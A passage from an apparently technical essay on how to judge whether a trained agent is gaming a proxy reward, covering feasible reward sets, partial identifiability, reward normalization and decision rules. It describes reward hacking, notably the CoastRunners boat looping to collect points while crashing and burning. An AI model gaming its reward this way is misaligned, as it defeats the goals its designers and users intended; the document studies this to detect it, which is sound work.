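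Removing the zero reward does not help much. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses the example of someone who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. The set includes a reward of 1 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, because the muffin is an optimal choice under it, and under this reward the cake is no worse than the muffin. A weaker test would count a policy as gaming if it never does better than the demonstration under any reward in the set and does worse under some. But every departure from the demonstration that raised the proxy would then count as gaming, because the set also contains a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do and 0 for everything else, and any policy that behaves differently from her does worse under that reward.

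A policy that departs from the demonstration might be much better, but it cannot have a higher return under any reward function in the set, because the set contains only reward functions for which the demonstration is optimal. If the demonstrations were human games of Go, AlphaGo's Move 37 could at best tie with ordinary human play.

### Demonstrators who fall short

People rarely do a task perfectly, so we can instead assume that the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return by an amount between L and U:

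L ≤ J*(R) − J(π_E, R) ≤ U

Setting L and U to 0 gives back the original feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues restrict rewards to values between −1 and 1, because otherwise multiplying the reward could make the shortfall arbitrarily large.

An example simplified from one of their proofs shows what the two bounds do. Someone always chooses a muffin over soup. Soup is worth 0, and the muffin's value is unknown.

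| Assumed shortfall | Possible values of the muffin | Soup compared with the muffin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | Worse or tied |
| 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.2 to −0.1 | Better under every reward |

Raising U admits rewards under which soup is better, but it keeps the zero reward, whose shortfall is 0. Raising L above 0 removes the zero reward and ensures that some policy beats the demonstration by at least L under every remaining reward, so improvements can show up as higher reward.

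With more than two options, we can no longer tell from the demonstrator's shortfall which alternative is the improvement. Suppose cake is back on the menu and the muffin is worth 0. Eating cake is an improvement if cake is worth 0.15 and soup 0, but a mistake if soup is worth 0.15 and cake −0.5. The demonstrator's shortfall is 0.15 under both rewards.

The same thing happens in general. Suppose a reward function gives c to the actions that a deterministic policy π would choose and 0 to all others. Then π earns c, the most any policy can earn, and the demonstration earns c(1 − δ), where δ is the share of its time the demonstration spends on actions π would not choose. Setting c to L/δ makes the shortfall exactly L, so this reward function is in the set whenever δ is at least L. Any deterministic policy that differs this much from the demonstration is therefore optimal under some reward function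 in the set, so it cannot be poor under all of them.

The bounds have to come from outside the data, because how far a demonstrator falls short depends on the reward, which is what we are trying to find out.

### A degree of fit instead of membership

A single observation can also shrink the feasible set sharply. Suppose our muffin eater visits a hundred cafés and muffins are worth the same in all of them. If she eats a muffin every time, any value from 0 to 1 makes her behaviour optimal. If she orders soup once, only 0 does. To learn the set exactly, we would have to know what she does in every café. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even when rewards are weighted sums of known features, learning the feasible set can require observing the demonstrator at least once in every state.

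They propose to measure how well a reward fits instead of asking whether it fits perfectly. The non-compatibility of R with the demonstration is the shortfall itself:

C(R) = J*(R) − J(π_E, R)

A reward of 1 for muffins has a non-compatibility of only 0.01 if she orders soup in one café out of a hundred. If we know the demonstrator falls short by between L and U, the non-compatibility C(R) is the distance from her shortfall to that interval. We admit every reward R whose C(R) is at most some threshold Δ.

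In their main example, someone chooses a muffin over cake and soup. Two rewards assign 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, but one assigns 0.99 to the muffin and the other assigns it 0. Both make the cake the best choice, so neither is in the feasible set. The rewards' non-compatibilities are 0.01 and 1, respectively, which matches the intuition that only the second badly misrepresents someone who chose the muffin.

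If we presume the demonstrator is optimal, admitting rewards with non-compatibility up to Δ means assuming that the demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most Δ. Under these rewards, a policy can improve on the demonstrator, but by no more than Δ. The set still includes the zero reward, which has a non-compatibility of 0. The measure also depends on scale. If we divide the worse of the two rewards by 100, the cake is worth 0.01 and the muffin and soup are worth 0. Its non-compatibility falls from 1 to 0.01, the same as the better reward's, although it still ranks the three foods the same way. A threshold therefore means little until we put all the candidate rewards on a common scale.

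Lazzati and colleagues turn the measure into an algorithm that classifies one reward at a time as admissible or not. It estimates the demonstrator's return from her data and the best possible return by exploring the environment, then compares the difference with a cut-off. If the estimated difference can be off by ε, the algorithm may misclassify rewards whose true difference is within ε of Δ. When judging gaming, wrongly admitting a reward can only make it harder to show that a policy is poor under all admitted rewards, but wrongly excluding one could lead to condemning behaviour that is acceptable under that reward. It is therefore safer to set the cut-off at Δ + ε, which with high probability keeps every reward that belongs.

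### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, collect the rewards that fit several people at once. For each demonstrator k they declare an upper bound ε_k on her shortfall, and they keep only the rewards that satisfy

J*(R) − J(π_k, R) ≤ ε_k for every k

They fix the scale by requiring the values of a reward to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

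Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. A new demonstrator helps most if she spends time in state-action pairs that the others did not visit and her declared shortfall is small. Consider a reward function that assigns the same positive value to every state-action pair the earlier demonstrators visited and zero elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, but the new one is not, and her constraint excludes it if her shortfall under it is larger than the one she declared.

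None of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal. In one experiment, a walker crosses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knows how to use only one portal. Kim and colleagues picked a reward from the set and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under that reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled data, it barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to reward whatever demonstrators do often. In a second experiment, they trained a small language model on five demonstrators who each knew how to use one arithmetic tool. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

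Under sets of this kind, a policy can count as an improvement on the demonstrators. For example, a walker that uses all twenty portals may beat every demonstrator under many of the remaining rewards. But a constant reward still satisfies every constraint, so once again no policy is worse than the demonstrators under every reward in the set. Kim and colleagues address this partly by adding constraints and partly by selecting the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be much worse. For an admissible set, we can turn the comparison with the baseline into a constraint and exclude constant rewards by admitting only those under which the demonstrators beat the baseline by some margin.

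The method needs the bounds ε_k. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance. As with the correlation r in the previous section, a value that works well in training is not evidence of what anyone intended.

### What unlimited data leave open

So far the evidence has been demonstrations by people who act optimally or within a known distance of optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a framework that also covers other kinds of evidence. It treats a data source as a function f from a reward function to the data that someone with that reward would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Even unlimited data can therefore narrow the reward down only to a class of functions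 that produce the same data, which is called partial identifiability. One can describe a class by the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged.

Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a number greater than zero, which never changes how it ranks policies.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a robot might gain points for approaching the kitchen and lose them for moving away. Along any route the additions cancel, except for a term that depends on where the route began:

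J(π, R′) = J(π, R) − (1 − γ) × E[ Φ(s₀) ]

All policies face the same starting states, so every return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

An optimality-preserving transformation preserves only which actions are optimal. We can choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s. The new reward R′ must then make the average of R′ + γΨ(s′) equal to Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal under the old reward, and smaller than Ψ(s) for every other action. The gap can be any size, so the new reward can make a poor action almost as good as the best one and a decent action very bad.

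The table shows what some common data sources leave undetermined about the reward in a fixed environment. "Noisy" means that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value, as in inverse reward design's formula for designers. It also means that we know how noisy the person is. A run is a complete sequence of states and actions from the start.

| Unlimited data | What they leave open | Enough to rank any two policies? |
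|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that include every optimal action and no others | All optimality-preserving transformations | No |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the average the same | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of runs | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of runs | All of the previous row, positive scaling, and sometimes more | Not always |
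| Choices between gambles over runs | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, positive scaling, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are, while error-free answers show only their order. Suppose that three runs have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward and 0, 1 and 1.5 under another. Error-free comparisons of the runs are the same under both rewards. But a policy with an even chance of producing the worst or the best run has an expected return of 1.5 under the first reward and 0.75 under the second, so it is better than a policy that always produces the middle run only under the first reward. As Skalse and colleagues stress, noisy comparisons provide this extra information only if people's mistakes follow exactly the assumed pattern.

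### When the data settle a verdict

Skalse and colleagues also ask when data are good enough for a purpose. Let g(R) be whatever we want to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. A data source suffices if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Here we want to know whether a policy does worse than the reference policy, so g(R) is the answer to the question

Is J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)?

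The data therefore determine whether something counts as gaming exactly when the answer is the same for every reward function that fits them. This test does not depend on Skalse and colleagues' assumption that one true reward function produced the data.

Scaling and potential shaping never change the answer, so a source that determines the reward up to these two transformations is enough to answer every case. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour are enough in only some cases. Suppose a robot has enough battery to clean two rooms, the reward for a set of rooms is the sum of their values, and an expert cleaner always cleans the kitchen and the attic. The reference policy is an ordinary cleaner, who cleans only the kitchen. Two of the reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour assign 2 to the attic and 1 to the bedroom, but differ in the value they assign to the kitchen.

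| Rooms cleaned | Return if the kitchen is worth 4 | Return if the kitchen is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and attic (expert) | 6 | 4 |
| Kitchen only (reference policy) | 4 | 2 |
| Attic and bedroom | 3 | 3 |
| Bedroom only | 1 | 1 |

The expert's choice is the best available under both rewards, so watching her cannot distinguish them. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom does worse than the ordinary cleaner under the first reward but better under the second. One more question could settle which robot is better: would she rather have the kitchen clean, or the other two rooms?

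The data do show that cleaning only the bedroom is worse than cleaning only the kitchen under every reward that fits the expert's behaviour, even though she never did either. She could have cleaned the bedroom and the attic but never did, so all of these rewards value the kitchen above the bedroom.

This inference works because the two comparisons involve the same swap of one room for another. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so a known ranking of two policies also applies to any other two whose occupancy measures differ in the same way. If we have only a list of rankings, another ranking follows from it exactly when the difference between its two policies' occupancy measures is a sum of positive multiples of the differences for the listed rankings.

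The data may settle a question in one environment but leave it open in another. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, but noisy demonstrations determine only its average over the possible next states. If an action leads to those states with different probabilities after deployment, its average reward there could be almost anything. This particular problem does not arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

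With preferences, the class of admissible rewards also depends on what we think people are comparing. Most methods show people short segments of behaviour and assume that they favour the one with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two cars. One is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, and the other scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. The first has collected more reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, how far its decisions depart from optimal ones. In their study of human preferences in a grid world, this model predicted people's answers better than the total-reward model did.

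They also prove that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the original. Preferences based on total reward do not guarantee this in several situations, such as when people make no errors. The cleaning example shows that even the guarantee for regret is not enough for judging gaming, because two rewards can share an optimal policy and still differ on whether a robot did worse than an ordinary cleaner.

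### People of unknown rationality

All these results assume some link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer from behaviour if we do not know that link. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) is the person's policy.

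Every reward function fits every policy if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know the person's whole policy, so watching her in more situations would not help. They connect the result with Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

In science, the usual remedy when many theories fit the data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

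- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

They argue that any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the person's policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. They add that a few extra lines of code are enough to build each of the absurd pairs from the policy.

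Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair with the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. Someone who competently pursues R can also be described as pursuing −R and getting everything backwards, and this description is only slightly longer.

A sensible account of a person is probably more complicated than any of these, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. They reply that the few operations they use are short in any reasonable language.

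A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful. With preferences the choice matters, because an AI system that served R would do the opposite of one that served −R. The choice also matters for judging gaming, because replacing R with −R reverses every comparison of returns, so a policy that does worse than the reference policy under one does better under the other. If the admissible set contains −R whenever it contains R, no policy can be poor under every reward in the set.

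### Richer data and further assumptions

Richer data help once we have a model of the person. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data narrows the set of admissible rewards if each leaves open something that the other settles, although most common sources leave similar things open. Observing someone in several environments can help more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for people whose choices are noisy in a particular way. None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because a person's planner could be peculiar in every environment. Asking people directly has the same problem, since an answer is also behaviour, and people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

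Another response is to build better models of people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) surveys several attempts. Some draw on psychology, while others learn the model from data, which has proved difficult in practice. One study cited in the paper found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. Skalse and Abate do not expect any model to be entirely accurate, so they study how much model error an inference can tolerate.

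A more realistic model of human behaviour can also leave the reward more ambiguous. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that people give extra weight to the immediate present. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. If she divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. After joining, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she doesn't exercise. The paper proves that the behaviour of such people is generally not enough to identify the optimal policy for their reward. It also notes that the best policy for someone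 whose preferences change like this can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". People regularly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough and that data can supply the rest.

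We can remove the worst members of the set with a weak assumption, that the demonstrator does better than someone who acts at random. This excludes every constant reward. It also excludes the negative of every reward it admits, because reversing the sign would make the demonstrator worse than random. By the rule for adding up known rankings, however, this assumption alone lets us condemn little more than random behaviour and mixtures of it with the demonstration. To condemn a car that blocks an on-ramp, we would need a more specific assumption, such as that making people wait is bad.

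## Fixing what "poor" is measured against

If a robot earns a return of −7 under some reward, we cannot tell whether it did badly until we know what else it could have earned. To compare behaviour across a set of rewards, we need a comparison point below which behaviour counts as poor. If we also want to weigh a loss under one reward against a gain under another, we need a common scale. Different choices of comparison point or scale can reverse a verdict even when everyone agrees on the set of rewards.

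### Where to draw the line

So far the comparison point has been a reference policy, such as ordinary human performance. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this because if a trained system does worse than the reference policy, its designer might have been better off using that policy instead. But a worse reference policy makes the test easier to pass, so where ordinary practice is bad, a system can exploit its proxy and still beat it.

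Comparing with the best achievable policy avoids that choice, but it works badly with a set of rewards. Suppose a robot can polish the floor, worth 10 under one admissible reward and 0 under the other, or dust the shelves, worth 0 and 10. It can also do a quick round of both, worth 8 under each reward. The quick round is an obvious compromise, but it falls 2 short of the best under both rewards. We could allow some shortfall, but then we have to decide whether 2 is a large one.

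The best policy can also be hard to find. Laidlaw and colleagues tested policies in a small simulated world where a robot waters tomatoes. The policy trained directly on the true reward scored 8.54, while one trained on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy scored 9.17.

Doing nothing is a natural baseline for judging harm, since a system that leaves things worse than it found them under every admissible reward has clearly gone wrong. But this baseline is easy to beat, because even a robot that cleans only the attic to exploit its proxy does better than one that never moves. Inaction can also cause harm. For example, a car that does nothing on an on-ramp blocks it.

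The last candidate is a fixed share of the achievable range, for example halfway between the worst and best returns that any policy can reach. This accounts for how much was at stake, but whether a policy counts as poor then depends on the worst thing the system could do. If returns run from 0 to 10, a policy that earns 2 is 20% of the way up the range, but if the robot could also burn the house down, for a return of −990, the same policy is 99.2% of the way up.

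Two of these comparison points lead to different conclusions in a pandemic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The trained policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The reference policy had a true reward of −12.26. One policy trained on the proxy, again with a penalty for straying, reached −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. The proxy-trained policy therefore improved on the reference policy, but by only 21% as much as training on the true reward did. It is good enough if it only has to beat the reference policy, but not if it has to come close to the best known result.

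The reference policy is the more sensible baseline for judging gaming here. A system can miss an improvement because its training was weak or its designer made it cautious, and neither has much to do with exploiting a proxy.

### A constant that changes the plan

A robot that plans for the worst case also needs a comparison point, even if nobody chooses one deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in the appendix to their paper on inverse reward design. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, and a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary. Adding a constant to a feature changes every route's reward by the same amount under any one set of weights, so the best route under those weights stays the same. But that amount differs between sets of weights, so the route with the best worst case can change.

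Suppose one admissible reward counts only the first of two features and the other counts only the second. Action X has feature values of 5 and 3, and action Y has values of 1 and 4. The table shows the two rewards for each action under three choices of zero point.

| Zero point | Rewards for X | Rewards for Y | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 and 3 | 1 and 4 | X |
| Set Y's features to zero | 4 and −1 | 0 and 0 | Y |
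| Set X's features to zero | 0 and 0 | −4 and 1 | X |

An action whose features are all zero scores 0 under every reward. A cautious robot will therefore choose it over any alternative that does worse than it under even one reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "rewards need a reference point", and they tried three:

- The initial state. The robot gives its starting position a value of zero under every reward, so it tends to stay put when it is very unsure about the rewards.
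- The average features from training. The robot gives zero to the feature values it would have collected by optimizing the proxy in the training environment, so it tends to repeat what it did there.
- The other available routes. From each route's reward, the robot subtracts log ∫ exp(R(ξ)) dξ, where the integral runs over all routes ξ. This roughly corrects for how much reward the environment offers under R, and favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every reward.

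The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like those from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The initial state is a version of doing nothing, and the training average is a kind of reference policy. But the training average would be a poor standard for judging whether the robot is gaming the proxy, because it comes from optimizing that proxy. If the robot already gamed the proxy in training, the standard would include the gaming.

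### What rescaling can and cannot change

Subtracting the return of a reference policy removes the effect of each reward's arbitrary zero point, but not of its arbitrary scale. Multiplying a reward by a positive number keeps its ranking of policies but can change the average across several rewards. Suppose a behaviour gains 0.4 over the reference policy under one reward and loses 0.6 under another. Its average change is -0.1, but doubling the first reward raises the average to 0.1.

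| | Gain under the first reward | Gain under the second reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| First reward doubled | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 |

The doubled reward expresses the same preferences as the original, but the behaviour is now better than the reference policy on average. Any multiplier above 1.5 would have the same effect.

We can avoid the problem by asking only whether the behaviour is below the reference policy under each reward. Let R′ be R multiplied by a positive number c, with potential shaping (a bonus for moving between states) added. If both policies start from the same distribution of states, shaping shifts their returns equally and the shift cancels:

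J(π, R′) − J(π₀, R′) = c × [ J(π, R) − J(π₀, R) ]

Since c is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the question has the same answer for R′ as for R.

The robot and the human cleaner need to be compared from the same starting distribution, because otherwise shaping could reverse which of them has the higher return. Suppose we observe the robot in tidy houses and the cleaner in messy ones, and the shaping term assigns tidy states a higher potential. Shaping then lowers the robot's return by more than the cleaner's.

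A common scale becomes necessary once we ask how far below the reference policy a policy falls, or average its gains and losses.

### Equal variance

The most developed argument for a particular scale comes from moral philosophy. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) considers someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to pick the option with the highest average value, weighted by her confidence in each theory. But the theories have no common unit. Under one theory, it might be wrong to halve people's average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population, while under another it is wrong not to, and neither theory specifies how the two wrongs compare. Averaging over an admissible set of reward functions is the same problem, with reward functions in place of theories and policies in place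 of options.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose that theories in which a decision-maker has equal confidence should have "equal say". A theory that assigns every option the same value would have no influence on her choice, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a flat theory. If a theory's values for n options are the coordinates of a point, the straight-line distance to the nearest flat theory is proportional to the standard deviation of those values, so theories have equal say when their values have equal variance.

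They reach the same scale by thinking of theories as voters. If she becomes slightly more confident in a theory, her expected choice should improve by that theory's standards, and the improvement should be the same size for every theory. They prove that only equal variance satisfies this condition consistently. They acknowledge that the first argument depends on straight-line distance, and that other measures of distance lead to other scales.

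The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects that variance depends on how we count the options, so adding a copy of an existing policy changes it. Suppose a robot can clean the attic, clean the kitchen or do nothing. One reward gives 1 for the attic, the other gives 1 for the kitchen, and both give 0 otherwise. Each has a standard deviation of 0.47, so when we divide each reward by its standard deviation, the two jobs tie on average. Now suppose we count cleaning the attic from the left wall as a separate option, though nobody cares where the robot starts. The standard deviation of the attic reward rises to 0.50 and that of the kitchen reward falls to 0.43, so the kitchen wins.

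Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight each option by how probable it seemed before any evidence. This helps if we split one option into two versions that share its weight. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it does not help when the duplicate is an extra option with its own weight, and calls the weighting ad hoc.

For the correlation set, Liu and colleagues instead give every reward the same standard deviation over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Duplicating an action does not affect this standard deviation if the reference policy splits the original action's visits among the copies. But potential shaping can change it, so two rewards that rank every policy identically can end up on different scales. Fixing the standard deviation also barely limits the values a reward can assign to rare events such as crashes.

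### Equal range

We could instead divide each reward function by its range, the difference between the best and worst returns that any policy can reach. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue for measuring losses this way because a loss matters in proportion to how much reward was available. A loss of 1 is severe if the range is barely more than 1, however large the individual rewards are. Potential shaping and duplicate policies do not affect the range. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls this method, equal range, the "dumbest" it considers, but finds that it has the best formal properties.

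Equalizing ranges is again a problem because the range depends only on the extremes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine someone with 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely and recognizes little difference among forbidden acts. Equal range makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first. She therefore may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, although she is almost certain that she should. A reward function that rates all behaviour as either fine or terrible would dominate an admissible set in the same way.

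Both equal range and equal variance also depend on whether we fix the scale once or separately for each decision. Fixing it separately forces every reward to treat every decision as equally important. Gustafsson shows what can go wrong. Suppose two theories start out equally credible, and new evidence is about to raise one of them to 60%. Whichever theory that is, the person will then face a choice between two options:

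| | Value on the theory at 60% | Value on the theory at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Go up | 5 | 1 |
| Go down | 4 | 4 |

With only two options, equal range and equal variance both make the difference between the options equally large on the two theories. The person therefore follows the more credible theory and goes up. Before the evidence arrives, there is a 60% chance that it will favour whichever theory is true. On either theory, the plan of going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and the plan of going down has a value of 4, so the method has chosen a plan that is worse on both theories.

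Fixing the scale over whole plans avoids this result, but then a choice can depend on options that are no longer available. For a system that will work in many environments, it also means deciding in advance which environments to include and how much each one counts.

### Canonical forms and distances between rewards

Researchers who compare learned reward functions have to deal with shaping and scale as well. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC. It first converts each reward to a canonical form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

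C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over states S and S′ and an action A, drawn from distributions that the user chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term falls and the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The effects of raising the potential of s′ cancel in a similar way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and defines their distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for a reward and its negative. Since a correlation divides each reward by its standard deviation, EPIC in effect scales the rewards to equal variance after removing shaping.

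The random draws can include transitions that never happen. Gleave and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible after deployment. But in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data. Skalse and colleagues add that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

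Skalse and colleagues propose an alternative called STARC, a family of distances that take into account what is possible in a given environment. Its canonical form c(R) also removes differences that come only from moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. STARC then divides c(R) by a measure of its size, such as the achievable range, and measures the distance between the results for two rewards. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

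STARC distances also limit how far nearby rewards can disagree. If a policy does at least as well as the reference policy under R₂, then under R₁ it can fall below the reference policy by at most

U × (achievable range of R₁) × (distance between R₁ and R₂)

where the constant U is the same for every pair of rewards. Someone with a large admissible set could therefore check a few representative rewards and know roughly how badly the policy could do under their neighbours.

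The canonical form does not determine the scale, because the user still chooses how to measure size. Skalse and colleagues used 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments to test how well each distance correlated with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. With the usual measure of size, the square root of the sum of squares, the correlation was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. Using sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one poor combination of measures lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. All STARC distances agree up to constant factors, which is enough for a bound like the one above but not to determine the sign of an average. In the earlier example, a factor of 1.5 was enough to bring the average to zero.

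### A unit that the rewards share

Another approach is to pick something that every reward function values and give it the same value in all of them. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests making one dollar equally valuable on every theory, so that outcomes nobody expects do not determine the scale. This fails for a theory that hardly cares about money. The choice of unit can also favour one theory over another. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that the total view dominates almost every real decision if total and average utilitarianism are scaled to agree about worlds with one person, while the average view dominates instead if they are scaled to agree about worlds with an enormous population.

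The three-room house has the same problem on a small scale. The table compares the robot, which cleans the attic (worth 1) and the bedroom (worth 1.5), with the human, who cleans the kitchen (worth 2 or 3). The last two rows count five options: nothing, the attic, the bedroom, both of those rooms, and the kitchen.

| Common scale | Gain if the kitchen is worth 2 | Gain if the kitchen is worth 3 | Average |
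|---|---|---|---|
| Attic worth 1 under both | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Kitchen worth 1 under both | +0.25 | −0.17 | +0.04 |
| Equal range | +0.20 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Equal variance | +0.58 | −0.47 | +0.06 |

With the attic as the unit, the robot and the human cleaner tie on average. On the other three scales, the robot averages slightly higher. But the designer's preferences under each reward are the same on all four scales, and the robot always does better than the cleaner under one reward and worse under the other.

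## Poor under all, under most or on average

Given a set of admissible rewards and a reference policy, we can compare a system's behaviour with the reference under each reward. The results will sometimes conflict, so we need a rule for combining them into a single verdict. We could call behaviour poor if it scores below the reference under all of the rewards, under most of them, or on average. These rules can give different verdicts even in a case that everybody finds obvious.

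### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

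The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets again and again and timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward, meaning intermediate points that help an agent learn. Unlike potential-based shaping, the targets added reward on every lap and never subtracted any.

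The boat clearly went wrong, but the goal "finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others" doesn't determine how much an extra second matters, whether points matter at all, or how much damage is acceptable. The table describes three behaviours by four features. The numbers are illustrative, although the 1.2 for looping matches the 20% advantage that OpenAI reported.

| Behaviour | Finish | Points | Speed | Damage |
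|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary racing (reference policy) | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Looping | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unforeseen shortcut | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The shortcut is invented. It gets the boat to the finish much sooner but misses most of the targets, so an agent trained on points would not take it, though one trained on finishing time might. Suppose that three rewards are admissible:

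A = finish + speed

B = finish + points

C = finish + half of speed − damage

| Behaviour | Return under A | Return under B | Return under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary racing | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| Looping | 0.00 | 1.20 | −0.90 |
| Unforeseen shortcut | 1.90 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

Looping is worse than ordinary racing under all three rewards, so we can call it poor without choosing between them. The shortcut is better than ordinary racing under A and C but worse under B, so it is undecided. That seems right, because some people would admire the shortcut, others would say the boat had skipped the race, and nothing in the stated goal shows who is correct.

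The rule has to compare the two behaviours under the same reward each time. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several rules, including a stricter one called interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its highest possible value is below another option's lowest. Looping ranges from −0.90 to 1.20 and ordinary racing from 1.15 to 2.00. These ranges overlap by 0.05, so interval dominance would not reject looping. But the overlap comes from comparing looping under B with racing under C, which is meaningless when each reward has its own arbitrary zero point.

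### Adding the reward the agent was trained on

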